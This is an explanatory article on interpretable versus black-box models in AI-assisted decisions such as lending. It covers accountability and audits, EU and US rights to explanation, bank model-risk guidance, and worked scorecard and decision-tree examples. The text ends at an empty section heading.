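# Interpretable models for AI-assisted decisions: auditing them and justifying them to non-technical decision-makers

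## What makes an AI-assisted decision interpretable?

Banks, public agencies and employers use predictive models to help decide who gets a loan, whose benefit claim needs a closer look and which applicants reach an interview. An AI-assisted decision is one that a person makes with the help of such a model's output. Most of the people who approve, apply or defend these models, or live with their results, did not build them. One proposal for helping these people is to use interpretable models, which are simple enough for a person to read. The main alternative is to keep a more complex model and attach an explanation to its output.

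### From data to decision

An organisation turns to a predictive model when it wants to know something it cannot observe. A bank would like to know whether an applicant will repay, and a school whether a student cheated. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, set out the steps from there. The bank starts from features, meaning things it can measure, such as age, salary and how much of their available credit the applicant already uses. From the records of past borrowers, a learning program has produced a formula that turns such features into an estimated probability of repayment. Repayment is the target variable here, the measurable outcome that the model predicts. The bank also picks a threshold, the probability at which the decision changes. In symbols, the bank lends if

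p̂(x̃) > τ

and refuses otherwise, where x̃ stands for the features as the bank has recorded them, p̂ for the model's estimate and τ for the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.90 and an applicant scores 0.87. The recommendation is to refuse, although, if the estimate is sound, 87 out of 100 such applicants would repay.

The marks over the letters mean that both quantities can be wrong. The file may contain a mistyped salary, and the formula may be inaccurate for certain kinds of people. Freiesleben and colleagues call a decision "epistemically correct" if the true features and true probability would lead to the same decision at the chosen threshold. They call it "normatively correct" if it matches what the applicant would in fact have done. The refusal at 0.87 can be epistemically correct but normatively incorrect, and better calculation cannot prevent this, because prediction from features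 is never perfect. Whoever sets the threshold decides how many good borrowers to turn away in order to avoid bad ones. Freiesleben and colleagues treat that as an ethical choice for which the decision-maker must take responsibility.

Once the threshold has been applied, people's control over the resulting action varies. *Transparent AI* (Ramachandram, Joshi et al., 2025), a white paper from the Vector Institute in Toronto, describes a loan officer who receives the recommendation alongside the income statements and employment history she would have read anyway. She may follow, modify or override the recommendation. Sometimes nobody has that role. *Transparency and Accountability*, a chapter of a Carnegie Mellon textbook, mentions hiring managers who did not know that a screening tool had already discarded many of their applicants. In the loan scenario in *Interpretable to Whom?* (Tomsett,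 Braines et al., 2018), customer-facing staff only communicate the result, and more senior employees have settled the business logic behind it.

So the formula is only one part of what produced the refusal. A person could understand it completely and still not know where the features came from, who chose 0.90, or whether anyone was free to disagree. The broader property is called legibility, which is the degree to which people outside the technical team can see what a decision was based on.

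### Interpretable models and black boxes

A model is interpretable if a person can read and follow its whole calculation. The standard example is a short points table that subtracts a fixed number of points for each missed payment, adds points for years in the same job, and sets a pass mark.

This definition is narrower than the best-known account, by the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) holds that there can be no all-purpose definition, because what counts as interpretable differs between domains. Usually, she writes, the builder restricts the model's form, either to make it useful to somebody or to make it fit what people already know about the structure of the field. A lender might insist, for instance, that estimated risk never falls as missed payments rise. For data arranged in columns, as lending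 data are, Rudin considers sparsity a useful measure, meaning that the model has few parts. She cites the psychological finding that people can handle seven items at once, give or take two. Sparsity is useless for photographs, since nobody can learn anything from a handful of pixels. Her definition ranges from models a reader can take in whole to models that obey one light restriction and may otherwise be any length. A board member could not read the latter, so the definition here is narrower.

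A black-box model is one whose calculation is too complex to follow or is kept secret. Rudin's example of secrecy is COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions. It draws on more than 130 factors and its formula is a trade secret, but Rudin concludes from the documentation that it would count as interpretable if the company published it. A large neural network with published weights is open to inspection but too complex to follow. Outsiders at least know which variables go into the network and can run tests on it, whereas they may not even be able to submit a trial case to a secret formula. Secrecy can also encourage complexity, as Rudin points out, because rivals can easily work out a very simple secret formula from its outputs, which gives the vendor a reason to complicate it.

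The distinction matters for reducing opacity because publication can end secrecy without making a model less complex. Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, think complexity is blamed too much for opacity. In their view, organisations often choose to be opaque, citing trade secrets or the risk that applicants will game the system, when they could disclose a good deal about even the most inscrutable model, including the characteristics of its training data and its main design parameters.

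Opacity can also depend on the reader. Burrell (2016), in *How the machine thinks*, lists technical illiteracy as a source of opacity, alongside secrecy and the scale of the algorithms. Publishing a formula does not make it understandable to someone who cannot read formulas. Training only partly solves this problem. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) adds that people competent to understand a machine in principle may fail in practice because it has too many connections and weights to go through.

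### Explanations added afterwards

A post-hoc explanation is an account of a black-box model's output that a separate method produces afterwards. One refused loan shows the difference:

A bank that uses a points table refuses an applicant because three missed payments took 30 points off her score and left her below the pass mark. She can redo the sum herself. If the bank refuses her using a black-box model instead, a second program tests the model on altered copies of her file and lists missed payments as the most influential factor.

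The points table shows her the calculation itself, while an explanation of the black box only estimates the calculation and may be wrong. An explanation is faithful when it describes what the model computed. Rudin illustrates an unfaithful explanation with a model that predicts re-arrest from age and criminal history and never uses race. Because both features are correlated with race in the data, an explanation program could reproduce the predictions fairly accurately with the rule that a person will be arrested "because they are black", even though the model doesn't use that rule.

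Sources disagree about what "interpretability" and "explainability" mean. For Ramachandram and colleagues, interpretability concerns how a model functions internally and explainability concerns why it made a particular decision. Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025) divide the terms in the same way in *Managing explanations*, written for financial regulators. The US standards agency NIST does the reverse in *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), where explainability concerns "how", interpretability concerns "why", and transparency concerns "what happened". *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025), an interview study, found no clear line between the two main terms among practitioners, though 10 of its 15 interviews tied interpretability to the model's inner workings. Zhong (October 2026) still called the terminology inconsistent in *GFGE*. A manager therefore can't tell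 from a supplier's promise of an "explainable" system whether anyone can understand how the model works internally.

From here on, we call a model *interpretable* only if a person can read it. A *post-hoc explanation* is one that a separate method produces for a black box. We use the looser word *explainable* only where a source does. A *transparent* model is an interpretable one that its owner has also disclosed to the people concerned.

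### Following, predicting, understanding

Even in this narrow sense, interpretability is a matter of degree. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues expect a supervisor who asks whether a model is explainable to conclude "yes, to a certain extent", and the same is true of readability. One reason is that models differ in size. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) argues that no type of model is inherently interpretable, because a formula with many terms or a very deep decision tree can be harder to understand than a compact neural network. The other reason is that readers want to do different things with a model, some much harder than others.

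The least demanding form of interpretability is being able to follow a single decision. Rudin describes a credit model made of a long list of conditions, any one of which is enough for refusal, such as a recent delinquency together with a high share of delinquent accounts. The list might contain hundreds of conditions, but the bank only needs to show a refused applicant one that she met, and she can check it against her own records in a minute. This doesn't tell her what the other conditions are or how the bank treats other applicants.

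Predicting the model's answer requires more of the reader, who has to work out what the model will produce for a new case. Lipton calls this simulatability, meaning that a person can take the data and the model's parameters and step through every calculation in reasonable time. Researchers can measure this directly. The survey in *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) asked people multiple-choice questions about a formula's output and counted the correct answers. A good score shows that someone can calculate the output, but they can do that without understanding why the points have the values they do.

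Understanding the whole model means knowing what each part contributes and how the parts work together, including for people very different from the one whose case is being decided. It is the hardest of the three to achieve and the easiest to wrongly think one has achieved. Lipton gives the example of a flu-risk model that includes vaccination as an input. The weight on vaccination may be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and immune deficiency. Someone could read a positive weight correctly and still misunderstand the model by concluding that vaccines cause flu.

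### Who is asking

Tomsett and colleagues suggest asking to whom a system is interpretable, rather than whether it is. They sort the people involved with a system by role, and most of these roles apply to an ordinary lending decision. The questions below follow their account, with small additions to the manager's and the auditor's.

| Person | Part in a loan decision | What they ask |
|---|---|---|
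| Developer | Builds, tests and repairs the model | Where does it go wrong, and how can I improve it? |
| Caseworker | Enters the details and passes on or acts on the result | Did I put in the right information, and should I follow the recommendation this time? |
| Manager or board member | Approves the model and the rule for using it | Does this lead to good decisions, and can we defend it? |
| Auditor | Examines the model and its use from outside the building team | Does it meet the standard that applies to it? |
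| Affected person | Applies for the loan | Why did the bank refuse me, and how can I challenge or change that? |

Past borrowers have a stake too, since the model learned from their records, often without their knowledge.

An answer that satisfies one of these people can be useless to another. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues note that a model's overall behaviour matters mainly to developers, validators and regulators, while a customer wants the reasons for a single result. Interests also conflict, because a lender may fear that an applicant who knows the whole formula will game it. Some questions can't be answered from the model itself. According to the Carnegie Mellon chapter, before trusting a system for cancer prognosis, radiologists wanted to know how it compared with human experts, what data it had learned from, and whether it had information that they lacked. Even a readable formula would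 not answer the first two questions.

Tomsett and colleagues suggest that decision-makers who do not operate the system themselves will gain little from seeing its internal workings and will depend on explanations of its outputs. They inferred this from people's roles and did not test it. If they are right, the case for readable models is weaker, because a points table would help developers and auditors more than it would help the board.

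### Audits and the errors they look for

An audit is a structured check of a model and its use by someone who did not build it. In *AI auditing*, Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024) say an audit must have a specific target, stated expectations to measure it against, and the aim of holding someone accountable. Holding people accountable means making them answer to others who can judge them and impose consequences. The auditor may work for the same company as the engineers, provided the auditing is adequately separate from the engineering.

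An epistemic error is a decision that departs from what correct data and sound inference would support, given the risk the organisation has chosen to accept. For example, a bank makes an epistemic error if it refuses an applicant because the file shows three missed payments when there was only one. A moral error is a fault in a decision's aims, the reasons it is allowed to rely on, how it weighs different mistakes, or how it distributes burdens. It can occur even when the predictions are accurate. A moral error differs from a failure to be "normatively correct" as Freiesleben and colleagues use the term, because they judge a decision against the organisation's own principles and set aside challenges to those principles.

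The bank made no epistemic error in refusing the applicant who scored 0.87 if her file was accurate and the estimate was sound, even if she would have repaid every instalment. It may still have made a moral error, depending partly on whether the threshold of 0.90 was defensible. She could know every term of the formula and still not know whether it was.

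## To whom must an organisation answer for a decision, and what do they ask of it?

The applicant who scored 0.87 might ask the bank who chose a threshold of 0.90, and why. So might her lawyer, a journalist, the bank's own risk committee or a government inspector. Only some of them can make the bank answer, and fewer can act if the answer is poor. An organisation needs legibility largely because of these people, since its staff cannot defend a decision to those entitled to an answer unless they can see what it was based on.

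### Actor and forum

The political scientist Mark Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), defines accountability as a relationship between an actor, a person or organisation that has to explain and justify its conduct, and a forum that can question that conduct and pass judgement on it. The forum might be a court, an auditor, a parliament or a superior. The actor may then face consequences. Bovens was writing about EU institutions, but much later research on accountability for algorithms starts from this definition.

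Suppose the refused applicant complains to a financial ombudsman. The bank first has to tell the ombudsman what data it used, what procedure it followed and why it refused. The ombudsman can then question the bank, for instance about whether the missed payments happened and why they count for so much. Finally, the ombudsman passes judgement. Bovens points out that many ombudsmen cannot impose penalties themselves, and that the consequences may come from another body or consist of bad publicity. But consequences have to be possible, because otherwise the bank is only supplying information.

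For a similar reason, Bovens does not count transparency as accountability. A bank that publishes its points table gives critics information they can use, but nobody in particular has to examine it, and the bank need not reply to anyone who does. Consulting customers before the launch doesn't count either, because accountability concerns past conduct. The prospect of being held accountable can still influence what organisations do beforehand, since a lender that expects a supervisor to ask about the 0.90 has a reason to choose a figure it can defend.

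An organisation usually faces several forums at once, which Bovens calls the problem of "many eyes". A court asks whether the refusal was lawful, an auditor may ask whether the bank followed its own procedures, and a consumer group may ask whether it treats its customers fairly. Each wants different information and applies its own criteria, so a bank that has satisfied its auditors can still lose in court. Forums also differ in power. The applicant has the most at stake but, on her own, few ways to make the bank respond. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026) lists what organisations may do when people in her position challenge them: comply, negotiate a partial change, deflect responsibility, or refuse to account for themselves.

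### What goes wrong when nobody can read the model

Suppose the bank bought a black-box model from a vendor. The ombudsman will have trouble even establishing who should answer for the decision. In *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022) revisit co-author Helen Nissenbaum's 1996 argument about the "many hands" that build a computer system. When such a system does harm, the most visible cause is often far removed from the decisive choice. In the bank, a caseworker typed in the applicant's details and passed on the result. A manager set the threshold. The vendor's developers chose the training records and the target variable, and they may have built on a component that another company had trained for general use. If the refusal was a mistake, each of them can plausibly blame someone else.

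Bovens describes several ways for a forum to assign responsibility when many people contributed to a decision. It can hold the organisation liable as a whole, make the person at the top answer for everyone below, treat every member as equally responsible, or judge each person by their own contribution. Bovens considers this last approach the most morally adequate. An unreadable model also hinders it the most, because the ombudsman can't tell whether the refusal came from the training records, the target variable or a typing error.

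The ombudsman and the bank both need some understanding of how the refusal came about. The ombudsman has to establish that the refusal was wrong, and the bank has to find out what to repair. This remains true if the ombudsman holds the bank liable and leaves it to sort out the blame with its vendor, although that approach can work well where compensation is the only issue.

A readable formula does not settle who is responsible either. Cooper and colleagues think interpretability may be important for identifying the accountable people but is not sufficient. Only a record of the design process shows who decided to take off 10 points for each missed payment, and on what evidence. According to *Accountability Capture* (2025), any kind of record-keeping can support accountability if it helps someone give an account to a forum. *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms*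 (2022) favours keeping such records throughout the process, starting when the organisation commissions the system.

The manager who approved the black box can report that it was accurate in tests, but she could not check how it produces its results and can't say why it treats a missed payment as it does. Once the model is in use, its errors are easy to excuse. Cooper and colleagues imagine a skin cancer detector with an expected accuracy of 94%. As long as it performs as promised, its developers can call every misdiagnosis an expected error. If its performance drops, they can blame a "bug". People may also blame the computer itself, which Nissenbaum compares to blaming the bullet for a shooting. With a points table, the manager can ask before she signs why a missed payment takes off 10 points, so she can't easily claim afterwards that she had no way of knowing how the model treated it.

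If the applicant appeals, the reviewer has her file and the number 0.87. He can look for mistakes in the file, but unless the vendor lets him run the model again, he can't tell whether correcting one would change the result. He also can't ask whether a factor weighed too heavily, because he doesn't know which factors mattered. He could ignore the number and assess the application afresh, which may help this applicant but leaves the model unexamined for everybody else. A post-hoc explanation would at least give him something to question, although *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* warns that such explanations can also create problems in how people perceive responsibility and control.

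### How clinicians account to one another

In Bovens's examples, the forum usually steps in after the event, often because something has gone wrong. In many workplaces, though, people account to one another routinely. *Holding AI to Account* (Procter, Tolmie and Rouncefield, 2022) describes this in breast cancer screening and treatment, where researchers observed clinicians at work.

In the UK screening programme, two radiologists read each woman's mammograms, and they write on the same form as the radiographer who takes the X-rays. The radiographer notes what the woman has said about her medical history, such as pain or a known cyst, and how the machine was set up. The first radiologist records whether to recall her for more tests and adds a brief comment, such as "new". The second radiologist reads the images and the comment and adds a final remark, in one case "BT I think, HRT related".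 This means little to an outsider, but a fellow radiologist knows what the writer would have looked for and can disagree on specific grounds. The clinic can also go back to the form if somebody later questions the decision.

Once the clinic has found a cancer, a larger group decides on the treatment. The responsible clinician summarises the patient's history, a radiologist presents the images and a pathologist reports on the tissue samples. Nurses and administrators can correct or add details, and surprising results prompt debate. The clinician then records the decision on a form in front of everyone. The group also considers the output of a model, the Nottingham Prognostic Index, which uses a formula to calculate a score from factors such as tumour size and grade. The group already discusses these findings, so a colleague who doubts the score can start by questioning them.

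The researchers also watched radiologists use a prototype program meant to replace the first reader. It marked suspicious areas on the mammogram but gave no reasons. Human readers added comments to their marks that colleagues could accept or dispute, but radiologists had to work out for themselves what might have prompted the program's marks. One radiologist dismissed "a whole row of markers" as sitting on harmless features. Another had noticed that the program often marked flaws along the edge of the film. The radiologists used such experiences to build what Procter and colleagues call a "biography" of the system, a working theory of how it behaved. The theory was likely to be partial and inaccurate because they didn't know in detail how the program worked. The program did not improve results in real-world settings, and clinics never adopted it.

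Procter and colleagues attribute this failure partly to the lack of reasons. However, the studies are old enough that the clinics still used film. The prototype also produced many false marks, so the fieldwork cannot separate the effect of opacity from that of inaccuracy. Radiologists might have accepted unexplained marks that were nearly always right. Procter and colleagues reply that a system's accuracy can vary with lesion type, setting and time, and that users will struggle to notice this without some account of its behaviour. They add that radiologists have to justify their decisions however accurate the software is. This second reply is stronger, because a good track record gives a radiologist some reason to recall a patient but doesn't give a colleague anything to examine in that patient's case.

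### The costs of being legible

Organisations have reasons to resist legibility, one of which is that people can game a model they understand. An applicant who knows the points table can aim for a higher score. This does no harm if she does it by paying her bills on time, because she becomes a better risk. But if the table rewards low use of available credit on the day of the check, she may be able to raise her score without reducing her risk by moving her debt somewhere the bank doesn't look. A bank that can read its own model can spot such features and replace them with ones that are harder to fake.

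The worry about disclosing a formula is stronger when the organisation is looking for people who hide something. Someone who conceals income from a benefits agency would gain a lot from knowing which patterns trigger a check. The agency could still show the formula to an auditor or a court, and tell each claimant the reasons that applied in her case. Secrecy also protects less than it seems to, because a broker who submits hundreds of loan applications can work out a simple formula, as a rival could.

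A vendor that has to publish its points table, rather than keep it as a trade secret, has less reason to pay for developing a good one, because a competitor can copy a short table in minutes. An organisation can reduce this problem by commissioning and owning the model itself. It can also protect the vendor's market by having the people who must check the model read it in confidence.

An organisation that understands its model also loses the excuse that it didn't know the reasons for a decision. A bank that knows why it refuses people, and records the reasons, has created evidence that others can use against it. Managers may therefore prefer not to know, which fits Cofone and Strandburg's view that organisations often choose opacity. But a forum needs that evidence to judge the bank's decisions.

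### What a refused customer can demand in the EU

The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) has done most to define an adequate account of a decision in EU law. The case began when a mobile phone operator refused a customer, identified as CK, a contract that would have cost €10 a month. The operator relied on an automated credit assessment by the company Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which had rated her as not creditworthy enough.

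CK turned to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the company to give her meaningful information about the logic of the assessment. The company went to court, arguing that anything it had not already told her was protected as a trade secret. In October 2019 the Federal Administrative Court found against it. The company had sent CK a score and said that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", which did not allow her to understand how it had arrived at the score. The ruling became final, but Vienna's city council refused CK's request to enforce it. The council held that the company had done enough, although the company had told her nothing more since the ruling.

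CK challenged the council before another court, which appointed an expert to say what information the company had to give her. The expert listed at least her personal data, the mathematical formula, the value the company had assigned to her for each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. These would have let her redo the calculation. So that CK could check this information, the expert also wanted a list of scores produced under the same rule in the six months before and after hers. CK had good reason to check, because the information she had received suggested very good credit standing, while according to the assessment actually used, she could not afford €10 a month.

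The Austrian court asked the Court of Justice what the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires in such a case. The Court answered in February 2025, more than five years after the first ruling in CK's favour. It held that the GDPR gives people a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data, so that they can contest the decision. The person must be able to understand which of her data the company used, and the company must explain even a complex calculation. Sending her a complex formula or a detailed description of every step is not enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result, which is known as a counterfactual explanation. If the result the company gave CK differed from the one it used, it also had to explain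 the difference.

The Court ruled that a company that believes the explanation would reveal a trade secret, or other people's personal data, must give the information in confidence to the supervisory authority or a court, which then decides how much the applicant may see. It also found that an Austrian law was incompatible with the GDPR because it denied access, as a rule, whenever access would compromise a trade secret.

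The judgment makes interpretable models attractive, although it does not oblige anyone to use one. A bank with a short points table can explain a refusal by describing the calculation it made. A bank with a black box has to produce an account that is both simple and true to what the model did, and the words "actually applied" leave little room for a plausible but wrong explanation. CK's experience also shows that a right to an explanation achieves little if nobody enforces it. She had an order from the authority and a final court ruling, but she still could not find out why she had failed the credit check.

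CK also faced two companies, one that produced the score and one that refused the contract. In an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice had held in December 2023 that a scoring company itself makes an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on its score. This makes it harder for either company to shift responsibility to the other. But the GDPR's right concerns decisions based solely on automated processing, so it is unclear whether it applies when a caseworker has a real say.

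Article 86 of the EU AI Act, *Right to explanation of individual decision-making*, partly fills this gap. It covers decisions that an organisation bases on output from most of the high-risk systems listed in Annex III, including systems used in employment and, as the leasing industry body Leaseurope notes, systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness. If such a decision has legal or similarly significant effects on a person, and she considers it harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights, she can demand a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The organisation that uses the system must provide this explanation, so a bank cannot simply send her to its vendor.

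It is less clear when people can start to rely on Article 86. The AI Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which came into force a few days earlier, postponed the obligations for high-risk systems. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), the delay for Annex III systems covers sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which now apply from 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so it appears to have kept the August 2026 date. But the postponed sections include the rules for classifying systems as high-risk, so a lender could argue that Article 86 doesn't cover any Annex III systems until December 2027.

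The revised Consumer Credit Directive, whose rules apply from 20 November 2026, gives borrowers a more direct way to question a lender's decision. If a creditworthiness assessment involves automated processing of personal data, the borrower can ask for a person to intervene. She can obtain a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing, give her own view, and request a review of the decision.

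### What a refused applicant can demand in the US

US credit law focuses on the reasons for each refusal. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender that refuses credit must send the applicant an adverse-action notice. The notice must state the specific principal reasons or tell her that she can request them. A statement that she failed to meet the lender's internal standards or reach the qualifying score is not specific enough.

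The official commentary on Regulation B describes how a lender can select the reasons when it uses a scoring system. One method compares the applicant's points for each factor with the average among people who scored at or just above the pass mark. The lender then reports the factors on which she fell furthest short. For the applicant with three missed payments, the figures might look like this:

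| Factor | Her points | Average among those who just passed | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | −30 | −5 | 25 |
| Use of available credit | 15 | 27 | 12 |
| Years in current job | 18 | 20 | 2 |

The bank would give missed payments as the main reason, followed by her use of credit. The commentary also allows the bank to compare her with all applicants instead, which could change the order of the reasons. So even with a fully readable model, the bank has some choice about what to tell her.

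The method needs separate points for each factor. A points table supplies them, but a black box usually doesn't, so the lender has to estimate each factor's influence with a post-hoc explanation. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which is responsible for Regulation B, stated in Circular 2022-03 that lenders may not use a complex model if this prevents them from giving specific and accurate reasons. It also warned that lenders who rely on post-hoc explanations must be able to check their accuracy. In Circular 2023-03, it added that a lender can't tick the nearest item on the bureau's sample form if the real reason is something else. Both circulars are guidance on existing law, so withdrawing them would not remove the duty to give specific reasons, which comes from the Act and Regulation B.

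In 2026 the CFPB narrowed Regulation B by removing disparate impact. Under that doctrine, a lender could be liable for a rule that fell more heavily on, say, one racial group, even if the lender had not intended to discriminate. The lender could defend the rule by showing that it met a legitimate business need which a less discriminatory rule could not meet equally well. Lenders still may not treat applicants differently because of race, sex or other protected characteristics. Auditors can still compare refusal rates between groups, but applicants no longer have a claim under Regulation B for an unintended disparity.

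### What bank supervisors ask

Bank supervisors are more concerned with how a bank controls all its models than with a single refusal. For fifteen years, US supervisors worked from guidance that the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued in 2011. Its central idea was "effective challenge", which means that objective, informed people should examine each model critically, identify its assumptions and limitations, and bring about changes where necessary. These people need the technical competence to find faults, enough influence in the bank for others to act on their findings, and an incentive to look for faults, which usually means independence from the developers.

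In Bovens's terms, effective challenge sets up a forum inside the bank. The challengers' competence lets them ask good questions, and their influence makes consequences possible. Specialists can challenge a black-box model by testing it, but an interpretable model lets more people take part. For example, a compliance officer with no training in statistics can ask why a missed payment lowers a score by 10 points.

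In April 2026 the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced the 2011 guidance. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) announces the new version, which still covers validation, monitoring, governance and vendor products. But it sets no enforceable standards, and supervisors will not criticise a bank for not following it. By Bovens's definition, such guidance cannot create accountability on its own, although supervisors can still act against unlawful or unsafe banking. The agencies expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It excludes generative AI, which produces text and other content, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks with some independence.

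The new guidance also defines a model as a "complex quantitative method" and excludes simple arithmetic and fixed rules that have no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them. A points table that a learning program derived from data on past borrowers would probably still count as a model, but one that managers wrote from experience probably would not, even if it led the bank to refuse the same applicants. The guidance encourages banks to challenge their models, so it may not cover some of the simple ones that are easier to challenge.

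Later in 2026 the OCC gave its examiners a separate framework, mainly for the generative and agentic systems that the April guidance omits. It refers to AI as "Super Intelligence", a term it uses for everything that US law has called artificial intelligence, including ordinary systems. Examiners can consider what a system has permission to do, what would happen if it failed, who is accountable for its use, and whether there is independent challenge. The framework suggests that banks could apply stronger controls where a failure would have worse consequences, however advanced the technology is. A simple rules-based program that can initiate transactions may pose more risk than a sophisticated model that only helps draft internal documents. So a bank could not treat a model as low-risk merely because everyone can understand it.

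Canada's banking supervisor covers AI and machine-learning models in the same guideline as traditional ones, Guideline E-23, which takes effect in May 2027. The supervisor expects banks and insurers to match their controls to the risk each model poses.

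## How do interpretable models work, and what accuracy do they cost?

An experienced loan officer could write a points table from memory, and a learning program can produce a similar one by searching for the points that best fit the records of past borrowers. Programs can also build two other common kinds of interpretable model for data arranged in columns. A small decision tree uses a few yes-or-no questions to reach a prediction. A generalised additive model uses a curve for each feature to turn its value into a score, then adds up the scores.

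### A loan scorecard, worked through

Suppose a bank uses this invented scorecard, on which more points mean a greater risk of default:

| Item | Points |
|---|---|
| Missed a payment in the last year | +2 |
| Repayments above 40% of income | +1 |
| Under a year in current job | +1 |
| Account older than five years | −1 |

To turn a score into a probability, the bank first subtracts 3. This gives the log-odds of default, meaning the natural logarithm of the chance of default divided by the chance of repayment. The probability of default is then

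p = 1 / (1 + e^−(score − 3))

An applicant who has missed a payment, started her job six months ago and has held her account for eight years scores 2 + 1 − 1 = 2. Her log-odds are therefore −1, and her probability of default is 1 / (1 + e), or 26.9%. The bank refuses anyone above 20%, so it refuses her.

Staff don't have to handle exponentials, because only six totals are possible and the bank can print the result for each:

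| Score | Risk of default | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.8% | Lend |
| 0 | 4.7% | Lend |
| 1 | 11.9% | Lend |
| 2 | 26.9% | Refuse |
| 3 | 50.0% | Refuse |
| 4 | 73.1% | Refuse |

The applicant can see that with a full year in her job, she would have scored 1 and got the loan. A manager can work out the entire lending policy, because the four items allow only 16 combinations. The bank refuses eight of them. It refuses people with a missed payment unless they have an old account and neither of the other two risk factors. It refuses people without a missed payment only if they have heavy repayments, a new job and no old account.

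The second table also shows that the exact threshold matters little here. No score gives a risk between 11.9% and 26.9%, so moving the threshold from 20% to 15% or 25% would not change any decision.

### How a program chooses the points

The traditional way to build a scorecard from data is to fit a logistic regression, which uses the same formula but allows fractional weights, and then scale and round the weights. Rounding can make a small effect disappear or double its size, and the predicted risks may then no longer match the share of people who default. Ustun and Rudin (2016), in *Learning Optimized Risk Scores*, instead search for the best whole-number points directly. Their method, RiskSLIM, chooses the points that minimise

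(1/n) Σ log(1 + exp(−yᵢ sᵢ)) + C₀ × (number of items used)

Here n is the number of past borrowers and sᵢ is the log-odds that the card gives borrower i. The outcome yᵢ is +1 if that borrower defaulted and −1 if they repaid. The first part of the formula is the logistic loss, which penalises a wrong prediction more heavily the more confident it was. The applicant with log-odds of −1 would have added 0.31 to the sum if she had received the loan and repaid it, or 1.31 if she had defaulted. Someone with the lowest score on the card, whose predicted risk is 1.8%, would add 4.02 by defaulting.

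The second part adds a penalty of C₀ for each item on the card. C₀ is the largest increase in average loss that the builder will accept to drop one item. The builder also limits the points to a range of whole numbers, such as −5 to 5.

Using whole numbers for the points makes the card easier to use, but it also makes the best card harder to find. With 20 possible items and 11 possible values for each, there are more than 10²⁰ cards to consider. RiskSLIM uses cutting planes to avoid trying them all. A plot of the loss against the points is shaped like a bowl, and the program approximates the bowl with flat planes that touch it from below. It finds the best points under this approximation, adds another plane there, and repeats. Because the planes never rise above the bowl, they give a lower limit on the loss that any card could achieve. When the loss of the best card found so far reaches that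 limit, the program has proved that no better card exists.

The simplest version of this search can get stuck. On an artificial dataset with 50,000 records and 20 features, it had found only a poor card after six hours. Ustun and Rudin's version also divides the possible cards into regions and discards any region that cannot contain the best one. It found a good card in nine minutes and the best one in just under four hours.

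If a provably optimal card performs badly, the requirements must be too strict for the data, whereas a rounded card may also perform badly because of the rounding. The builder of an optimal card can then relax one requirement, such as the limit on items or a cap on how far predictions may differ between groups, and see how much performance improves.

*FasterRisk* (2022) omits that proof to run faster. It finds one good short model with fractional weights, generates many others that are nearly as good, and converts each into whole-number points. This takes a few minutes on a personal computer and gives the bank a collection of cards to choose from.

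A scorecard becomes harder to read as it gets longer. Rudin's limit of about seven items is only a rule of thumb, but a reader would struggle to say which combinations on a 40-row card lead to a refusal, even though a clerk could still add up the points. Overlapping items can make even a short card hard to read. If a card has separate rows for income, repayments and repayments as a share of income, a reader can't judge the effect of a pay rise from any one row.

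### Small decision trees

Each point on the loan scorecard multiplies the odds of default by e, or about 2.7, so a missed payment, which is worth two points, multiplies them by about 7.4 for every applicant. In reality, missed payments might strongly predict default among new customers but only weakly among people who have banked there for twenty years. A decision tree can represent this difference because each answer determines which question comes next.

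Rudin describes the choice of a tree as another balance between error and size:

(share of past cases the tree gets wrong) + λ × (number of leaves)

A leaf is an end point of the tree, which holds a prediction, and λ is the penalty for each leaf. If λ is 0.01, an extra leaf has to reduce the error by at least one percentage point.

A tree with eight leaves can reproduce all the loan scorecard's decisions. A tree with two leaves, which refuses everyone with a missed payment and nobody else, would differ from the scorecard on two of the 16 combinations. With a penalty of 0.01 per leaf, the program would keep the smaller tree unless the larger one reduced the error by more than six percentage points. The size of the reduction would depend on how many borrowers had those two combinations and whether they repaid.

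Older programs build trees greedily, choosing the best first question, then the best second question, without revising earlier choices. According to Rudin, greedy methods might use 200 conditions where five would have been as accurate. Newer programs compare whole trees and use mathematical bounds to rule out most of them without examining each one. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared one of these newer programs, GOSDT, with ordinary decision trees. GOSDT's trees were much smaller and only slightly less accurate, but took about a hundred times longer to fit.

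In the same study, the researchers limited ordinary trees to six questions deep, because deeper ones would typically have had hundreds or thousands of branching points and leaves. Even a six-question tree can have 64 leaves. An applicant could easily follow the six questions that led to her refusal, but a board member would find it hard to describe the effect of 64 leaves on applicants in general.

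### One curve for each feature

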